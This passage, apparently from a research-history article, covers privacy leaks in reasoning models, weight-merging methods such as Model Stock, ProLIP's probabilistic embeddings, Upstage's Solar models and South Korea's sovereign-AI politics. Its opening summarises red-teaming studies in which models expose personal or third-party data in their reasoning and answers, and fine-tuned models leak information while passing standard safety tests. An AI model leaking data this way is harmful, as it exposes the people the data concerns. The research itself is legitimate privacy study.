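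They also read 200 leaks to find the causes. In the traces, 75% were repetition, such as writing down the user's age when asked for it. The most common cause in the answers, at 40%, was that the model misunderstood what the situation required. A method that stops models from repeating data would therefore still leave many leaks in the answers.

The study covers only open models, since many commercial services hide their raw traces. Most of the evidence comes from single questions about invented people, because one part of the website test took up to 18 hours on two high-end processors. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the leaks. However, a later paper, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), reported similar results for newer models and a different kind of data. The models had to protect records about third parties, and the share of replies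 that exposed them only in the reasoning ranged from 3% for the largest Gemma 4 model tested to 49% for the worst model. For Qwen3 8B, switching on reasoning cut leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. As in the earlier study, telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

Oh and Yun, with Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), have since found that ordinary fine-tuning can also damage privacy. They fine-tuned six models on harmless material, such as emotional conversations and code that prints its internal variables. The models began to share information inappropriately but kept their scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not notice the problem.

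### Model merging

Fine-tuning, the further training of a general model for a particular task, can also damage robustness. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. Fine-tuning on those labels makes it much more accurate on ImageNet but slightly less accurate on sketches, artworks and other unusual images. An earlier method, Model Soup, improves accuracy on both kinds of image by averaging the weights of many fine-tuned models, but it requires training dozens of them. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, showed how to get much of the same benefit from two fine-tuned models.

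They began by fine-tuning 50 copies of CLIP that differed only in their random seed, which controls things like the order of the training images. Each layer's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. In every layer, all 50 points were almost equally far from the pre-trained weights, and the angle between any two of them, measured from the pre-trained weights, was almost the same. The points therefore lie on a thin shell around a common centre. Single models were 13.13 units from this centre, with a standard deviation of 0.004, while averages of two models were 9.19 units away and averages of five were 5.63.

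Accuracy rose as the distance to the centre shrank, from 79.7% on ImageNet for a single model to 80.6% for the average of all 50, and from 46.4% to 48.9% on five test sets of unusual or harder images. Even random weights did better when they were closer to the centre, which suggests that position matters more than the particular models in the average.

Model Stock estimates where the centre is without computing it. Two fine-tuned models and the pre-trained one define a plane, and the method finds the point on that plane nearest to the centre:

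w = t · (w₁ + w₂)/2 + (1 − t) · w₀

t = 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

Here w₀ is the pre-trained model, w₁ and w₂ are the fine-tuned ones, and θ is the angle between them as seen from w₀. Measured from w₀, the fine-tuned vectors have a common length *l*, so the inner product of any two of them is l² cos θ. The centre is the mean of very many such vectors, so its inner product with w₁, with w₂ and with their average is also l² cos θ. The squared length of the average is l²(1 + cos θ)/2. Dividing the centre's inner product with the average by this squared length gives *t*, the projection of the centre onto the average.

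If the angle is 60 degrees, *t* is two thirds, so the merged model is two parts fine-tuned average and one part pre-trained model. *t* is 1 if the two fine-tuned models coincide, and 0 if they are at right angles, because they have then moved in no common direction and the merged model is just the pre-trained one. With *N* models, *t* becomes N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ), which approaches 1 as *N* grows. In practice, two training runs proceed in parallel, and the software merges them layer by layer after every pass through the data.

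The table gives percentage accuracy for a small version of CLIP. The "greedy" soup averages only models that improve the result.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted test sets | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 63.3 | 48.5 | 0 |
| One fine-tuned model | 78.4 | 47.0 | 1 |
| Uniform Model Soup | 79.8 | 52.1 | 48 |
| Greedy Model Soup | 80.4 | 50.8 | 48 |
| Model Stock | 79.9 | 51.0 | 2 |

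Model Stock comes close to the soups' accuracy with one twenty-fourth of the compute. With stronger data augmentation, it reached 81.2% on ImageNet, just above the best soup's 81.0%, but was two points behind on the shifted test sets. On a larger CLIP model, it scored 87.7% on ImageNet and 73.5% on shifted images, compared with 87.1% and 68.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's introduction gives higher figures for Model Stock, 87.8% and 74.9%.

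The clearest evidence for Model Stock's weighting formula comes from a test on two finished models. A plain average of the two scored 47.8% on the distribution-shift test sets. The formula raised this to 50.4% with almost no change on ImageNet, so the gain in robustness comes from moving the average back towards the pre-trained model. Jang and colleagues did not have the resources to test the largest vision models.

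Model Stock uses the same merged model for every image. *DaWin* (Changdae Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) chooses the mixture separately for each image. It was a project with Yun and Han, published at a conference in 2025. (Changdae Oh, an intern at NAVER, is not Seong Joon Oh.) The researchers first measured how well this could work if the correct answers were known. A mixture of the pre-trained and fine-tuned CLIP models at one fixed ratio averaged 51.0% on the shifted test sets. Choosing the best ratio for each test set gave 55.0%, and weighting the two models by their actual error on each image gave 60.6%.

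Real users do not have the correct labels, so DaWin replaces the error with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels. The model with lower entropy is more confident and gets more weight. To save computation, the method groups images with similar ratios and merges the models once per group. It improved on the strongest competing method by 4.5% on shifted images and by 1.8% when merging models for eight different tasks. However, it will give too much weight to a model that is confidently wrong.

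Han also applied merging to unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. *NegMerge* (Hyoseo Kim, Han and Choe, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) combines several models fine-tuned on the examples to be forgotten. It keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in all of the models, then subtracts them from the original model. Agreement between the models indicates that a change comes from the unwanted data rather than from a particular training run. In a test that removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, NegMerge came closer on average to a model retrained without those images than competing methods did. A membership inference attack also gave almost the same score for the NegMerge model and the retrained one. Using the changes on which the models disagreed made unlearning worse.

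Yun and Han have since turned to how language models learn to reason. Developers often train these models on long worked solutions with many detours. Jaehui Hwang, Yun, Han and colleagues (2026) found that complete solutions add little and that heavily shortened ones still work. The middle of a solution contributed least, and models could apparently fill in missing steps from what they already knew. Green and colleagues had suggested that more efficient reasoning might also expose less private data, because there would be less to leak.

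### Probabilistic embeddings

While Yun and Han worked on merging, Chun focused on uncertainty in models that link images and text. This research began in 2019, when Chun spent three months at NAVER LABS Europe and led a research project for the first time.

CLIP turns each image and each caption into an embedding, a point in a shared space. Training pulls an image towards its own caption and pushes it away from all others. But "a train" describes every photograph of a train, and one photograph can have many correct captions. Datasets record few of these matches. In COCO Caption, a standard dataset, more than 80% of correct pairs are treated as wrong. If a caption fits three similar photographs of a train beside a station but is paired with only one, training pulls it towards that one and pushes it away from the other two. The best single point for the caption is then neither very close to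 the photographs nor very far from them.

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, used a probabilistic embedding instead. Their model, ProLIP, represents each input as a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance in every dimension. A general caption can then cover a wide area that includes many images. Earlier models of this kind needed an extra component to estimate the variance. ProLIP adds one special token to each input and takes the variance from that token's output, which requires almost no additional parameters.

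The score for an image *v* and a text *t* is

s = μ_v · μ_t − ½ · (sum of all σ_v² and σ_t²)

and the training error for each pair is

log(1 + exp(−y(a·s + b)))

where *y* is 1 for a recorded match and −1 otherwise, and the model learns *a* and *b*. Nobody labels the uncertainty. A larger variance lowers the score of every pair that contains the input, which increases the error on recorded matches and reduces it on all other pairs. A caption like "a train" resembles many images that the dataset does not pair with it, so it gains more from a large variance than a precise caption does.

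This was not enough to produce sensible uncertainties, so Chun and colleagues added an inclusion loss. To test whether a distribution p₁ lies inside another, p₂, they compute

H = log ∫ p₁² p₂ dx − log ∫ p₁ p₂² dx

Squaring a distribution emphasises its peak. H is positive when the peak of p₁ falls within the broader p₂, and zero when the two are equally wide. Training rewards the model when an image's distribution lies inside its caption's, and when a complete input's distribution lies inside that of the same input with 75% of its content hidden.

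After training on 1.28 billion examples, ProLIP classified 67.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly without using ImageNet's labels, compared with 67.2% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP, a later variant. Its average over 38 tasks was 57.9%, compared with 57.1% for CLIP and 56.7% for SigLIP. It was slightly worse at retrieval, which means finding the right image for a text or the right text for an image. It scored 53.0% there, while CLIP and SigLIP both scored 53.4%. With ten times as many examples, ProLIP reached 74.6% on ImageNet and CLIP reached 73.5%.

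These differences are small, so the case for ProLIP depends mainly on whether its uncertainty is useful. The model assigned more uncertainty to short, general captions than to long, specific ones. In one large collection, the most uncertain caption was "film series". It also assigned more uncertainty to texts than to images, but this is less informative because the inclusion loss had trained it to do so.

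The researchers classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a ferret", and used the uncertainties to weight each phrase. The weighting added 0.1 points without labelled photographs and 1.2 points with nine per class. A follow-up, *LongProLIP* (Chun, 2025), extended the maximum text length from 64 to 256 tokens but made general classification somewhat worse.

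Chun had joined NAVER with no publications and later wanted to become a professor, which required a doctorate. *Leaving Naver* (Chun, 2025), a post dated 4 July 2025, announced that Chun was leaving the company after seven and a half years to start a doctorate at Princeton that autumn. Chun's personal home page still listed the NAVER job as current in March 2026, but a paper from February gives Princeton as Chun's affiliation. That paper, *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), studied language models that compress a long text into a memory of fixed size. Training the models to predict whole passages instead of one token at a time improved question answering over long documents.

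## Ha in government and Kim at Upstage, 2021 to 2026

After 2020, Ha moved from research management into politics, while Kim built Upstage into a developer of large language models. Both were involved in the national foundation model project, the South Korean government's staged competition to develop domestic AI models. Ha became the first senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025. Two months later, the government chose Upstage as one of the project's five teams. Ha left his post in April 2026 to stand for parliament, lost a by-election in Busan on 3 June, and returned to government in August as standing vice chair of the national AI strategy council.

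### From NAVER to the presidential office

By 2024 Ha was head of the AI Innovation Center at NAVER Cloud. The Korea Times credits him with leading the development and commercialisation of NAVER's Korean language model. He was also a prominent spokesman for the industry. According to Asia Economy, he sometimes attended more than 40 events a month and was a regular guest at seminars held by the government and the National Assembly. An industry source told the newspaper that Ha was the key figure in putting sovereign AI on the policy agenda.

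President Lee Jae-myung created the post of senior secretary for AI and appointed Ha to it on 15 June 2025. Ha's responsibilities included a plan for 100 trillion won of AI investment and a national AI computing centre.

### The argument for sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is the policy that a country should be able to build and run its own advanced AI models. Ha's argument for it starts from the risk that Korea could lose access to foreign models. In June 2026 the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha said in August that such controls could return at any time. He expects them to become more likely as models get better at hacking.

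He also argues that losing access would harm much more than the AI industry. In an interview published by 최 and 안 (2026), in *[일문일답] 하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*, he said that a gap in access to intelligence leads to a gap in almost every industry.

Ha believes the state should pay for AI because no country except the United States and China can compete by leaving it to private companies. He wants the government to provide laws, institutions and money while companies do the research, according to 안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*. Before his first appointment, he proposed that the government supply AI processors to Korean companies and that the companies release their language models as open source in return. He also wanted Korea to lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence.

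Ha does not want the subsidies to be permanent. Under a government programme called "AI for All", people would use Korean AI assistants, and data from that use would improve the models, which would attract more users. Once users were willing to pay, the government could withdraw. In October 2026 he said that to become one of the top three AI powers, Korea had to be competitive in electricity, chips, data centres and robotics as well as in models (김, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI 모델만 잘해선 3강 못 간다…생태계 전체 키워야"*).

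One objection is cost. The newspaper 이데일리's *5조 프론티어 AI, 독파모 다음은?* (2026) put expected public spending on frontier AI (models at the level of the world's best) at more than 5 trillion won. That is large for a government programme but small by the standards of the leading companies. Anthropic alone raised about 158 trillion won in November 2026 through its stock market listing and a private share sale, according to 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'*.

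Korean models are also well behind. Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, said in a speech reported by 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"* that the best Korean model scored 47 points in tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for China and 63 for the United States. He also said that about 91% of Koreans who used an AI app in October 2026 used ChatGPT. This shows how dependent the country already is, but it means Ha's cycle of users and data would have to start with few users.

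Korean companies can already download strong Chinese models for free. The government aims to overtake the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*. An export control cannot remove a model that a company has already downloaded, so Ha's argument is about future models. He accepts that Korea would not need its own frontier model if foreign open models were enough, but he argues that the most powerful models may not be released at all.

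Ha also had a commercial interest when he first made this case, because the policy he recommended would have helped his employer, NAVER. He told the news service MLex in August 2024 that NAVER was promoting sovereign AI as a business model and had won contracts from countries worried about dependence on superpowers (MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024)). This does not make the argument wrong, and he has continued to make it since leaving the company.

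### Solar and depth up-scaling

Upstage started with document recognition and consulting, then began to build its own language models under the name Solar. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model with 10.7 billion parameters, which the team released for free use. They made it with depth up-scaling, a method that enlarges an existing model instead of training a new one from the beginning. Dahyun Kim is the paper's first author, and Sung Kim and Hwalsuk Lee are co-authors.

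A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. *XMainframe* (2024), a paper on a model for old mainframe software, describes the procedure for a base model with *n* layers:

1. Make a second copy of the model.
2. Remove the last *m* layers from the original and the first *m* layers from the copy.
3. Join the two parts to make a model with *s* = 2(*n* − *m*) layers.
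4. Continue training the enlarged model.

With a 32-layer base model and *m* = 8, the enlarged model has 48 layers. Layers 1 to 24 of the base model come first, followed by layers 9 to 32, so layers 9 to 24 appear twice. Joining two complete copies would send the output of layer 32 into layer 1, which has learned to process the initial representation of the text. Removing the last eight layers of the first copy and the first eight of the second reduces the mismatch, because the output of layer 24 goes into layer 9 instead of layer 25. The enlarged model still performs worse than the original at first, so it needs further training.

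The main advantage of depth up-scaling is simplicity. It produces an ordinary model with more layers, whereas mixture of experts, another way to enlarge a model, requires special arrangements for training and running the model. Mixture of experts divides parts of the network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the instruction-following version of SOLAR outperformed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a well-known mixture-of-experts model.

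Other developers adopted the idea. The XMainframe researchers used it to enlarge a 7-billion-parameter coding model to 10.5 billion. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) compared several ways of creating the extra layers, including averaging existing ones, and found that copying the middle layers gave the lowest error at the start of training. It also found that making the layers wider was very unstable. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) tested a newer method against SOLAR's and others.

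### Solar Open and Solar Open 2

Upstage later used mixture of experts in Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model that was its first for the national project. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) describes the shortage of Korean text as a central problem. The team generated 4.5 trillion tokens of artificial training data and planned a 20-trillion-token curriculum in which the mix of data and the required quality changed as training went on.

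Solar Open 2, which Upstage released on 22 July 2026, has 250 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion for each token. Its design differed so much from its predecessor's that Upstage could start only about 2.3% of its parameters with weights from Solar Open. The developers filtered 20 trillion tokens of training data down to 10 trillion, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

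Upstage designed the model as an agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It trained the model partly in OfficeVerse, a system that generates office tasks from public data, has the model produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents, and grades them automatically. On Ko-GDPval, a test of Korean office work, the model scored 86.8, up from 3.4 for Solar Open and about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model more than six times as large. Upstage reported this comparison, and had specially trained the model for this kind of work. On English tests, Upstage described Solar Open 2 only as competitive with the best open models of similar size.

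Kim also cited low running costs as an advantage. He said that some recent models need 16 of Nvidia's B200 processors, while Solar Open 2 can run on two (안, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"*). Nota AI, another Korean company, made the compressed version that runs on two processors. Lee, still Upstage's chief technology officer, said that a new way of handling long documents had cut memory use and computation to about a quarter of the previous level.

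### The national foundation model project

The project gives selected teams money, data and computing power, then removes some of them after each evaluation. In August 2025 the government chose Upstage, NAVER Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. NAVER Cloud and NC AI were no longer in the project by the second evaluation a year later. 정 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* that the start-up Motif Technologies had joined through an extra round of applications.

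On 18 August 2026, the science ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the second stage and Motif had not. The table shows the scores the ministry published two days later (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best score | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
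| Korean benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG |

Upstage did not come first in any category. Motif had the best result on the international benchmark but lost because of low marks for usability, according to a vice minister quoted by 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. The gap between first and fourth place was 4.0 points on the benchmarks, 2.4 in the experts' scores and 5.0 in the users' scores (안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). With margins this small, the result may have depended on how much weight the ministry gave to each part. Outsiders cannot check this because the ministry did not publish every team's score in each part. Motif objected to the decision.

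The ministry plans to choose two final winners in early 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. By September, there was speculation that it would replace the project with a new one for frontier models. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the government would pursue both (정 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “독파모 계속된다…프런티어 AI에도 도전”*). Under the plan announced in October, one programme would try to build a model of the highest international standard, and another would adapt the existing models for particular industries. In November, Eom said that support would continue after the third evaluation, but the government was still discussing what form it should take.

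### The dispute over Ha's Upstage shares

Ha stood in Busan's Buk-A constituency for the ruling Democratic Party. He lost to Han Dong-hoon, an independent and former justice minister who had made Ha's links with Upstage a central issue of the campaign. Han said there was a serious conflict of interest because Upstage had entered the national project and received state-backed investment while Ha was the presidential AI secretary. *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory* (Jun, 2026) sets out the claims and the company's reply.

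Ha owned Upstage shares while he was in office. According to Upstage, he became a non-executive adviser on AI education in 2021, with NAVER's approval, and was paid in shares that he would earn over six years. When he entered government, 4,444 shares he had not yet earned went back to Kim, the largest shareholder, at their face value of 100 won each. The other 5,556 went into a blind trust, as Korea's public ethics law provides. Upstage said that this followed standard procedures and that start-ups commonly paid advisers in shares.

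Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Han, questioned the transfer to Kim. The shares were reportedly worth tens of thousands of won each in private trading, and Hong said the low price could raise a reasonable suspicion that Kim was only holding them until Ha left office. Upstage said the shareholder agreement required their return at face value. Jun's article contains no evidence that Kim promised to give the shares back or that Ha influenced the choice of Upstage. It also quotes no reply from Ha.

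Ha had a financial interest in Upstage when he took office in June 2025, and the government selected the company that August. According to Jun, Upstage also received 560 billion won from the Korea National Growth Fund, a government-backed investment fund.

### Ha at the national AI strategy council

The presidential office nominated Ha as the council's standing vice chair on 30 August 2026. President Lee chairs the council, and Ha's post has the rank of minister. Lee's chief of staff said Ha was chosen for his expertise and his part in setting up the council, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. The previous vice chair had also left to run for parliament, so both of the government's main AI coordination posts had been vacant for months. Ha said urgent work had suffered during this gap.

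Jie (2026) reported in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* that he wanted the council to move from strategy to results that people could feel. He said the council could influence ministries by contributing to their performance assessments and giving its opinion on their AI budgets. One of his first aims was to speed up permits for data centres. He also wanted Korea to buy AI processors from more suppliers, including Korean ones, because relying on a single company was a risk in itself.

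Ha called for a review of the national project on his first full day in the post. He asked whether it still served its original purpose and could narrow the gap with the leading models. When asked about Motif, he declined to judge individual companies. A week later, he said both evaluations had been disappointing in some respects. He wanted the ministry and the council's experts to improve the criteria together. Any change to the final stage would affect three teams, including Upstage.

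Ha's position on legislation has changed since he worked at NAVER. In 2024 he advised the government and parliament to pass narrower laws that would promote the industry and educate users, instead of spending time on a comprehensive AI law. South Korea nevertheless adopted an AI Basic Act. On 6 November 2026, Ha said he wanted to put this act at the centre of all AI legislation, so that companies could predict the rules and the public could feel safe. The council approved a framework for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). Members of the current parliament had proposed 477 bills on AI, at more than four times the previous parliament's monthly rate. Ha's two positions are compatible if he was worried about delay in 2024 and is worried about inconsistency now, but he has not explained the change that way.

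On copyright, he supports licensing and revenue sharing so that creators also benefit when companies use their work for AI. When he spoke in August about dangerous capabilities, he discussed hacking, mainly as a reason for other countries to restrict access to their models.

### Daum and the planned listing

In the first half of 2026, Upstage took over the operator of Daum, a web portal formerly owned by Kakao, and planned to combine Solar with Daum's search engine and content. On 9 June it decided to buy Timely, which has a platform for AI agents. A week later Kim presented the three businesses as "Upstage Company", according to 이 (2026), in *[종합] AI 모델부터 포털까지…업스테이지 컴퍼니, 에이전트 시대 연다*. Daum gives Upstage a way to reach the general public, which most of its earlier products did not. The company intends to use the portal in the final stage of the national project and to add Asian languages to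 its model (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

In December 2025, Upstage chose two securities firms to manage a stock market listing. In June 2026 it was aiming to list on KOSPI, Korea's main market, by the end of the year. Industry sources quoted by Cha (2026), in *Upstage eyes $3.3B valuation as AI startup races toward year-end IPO*, said its presentations to investors valued it at 3.5 to 5 trillion won. Bankers told Jun that the dispute over Ha's shares was unlikely to stop the listing but could lower the valuation, since much of the company's value depended on its place in the national project.

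By November the reported valuation was about 2 trillion won. Upstage had raised around 180 billion won in April and was seeking another 200 billion before listing. It was now considering a listing on KOSDAQ, the market for smaller and technology companies, partly because the Korea Exchange had recommended it. There is no direct evidence that the share dispute caused either change. The June figure was an estimate of what the company might be worth when it listed.

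Upstage said on 9 November that it expected Nvidia to invest in it, as Amazon and AMD had done earlier (이데일리's *업스테이지, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…‘솔라’ 글로벌 공략 확대* (2026)). On 17 November it partnered with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses. Upstage says it has not yet decided where or when to list.
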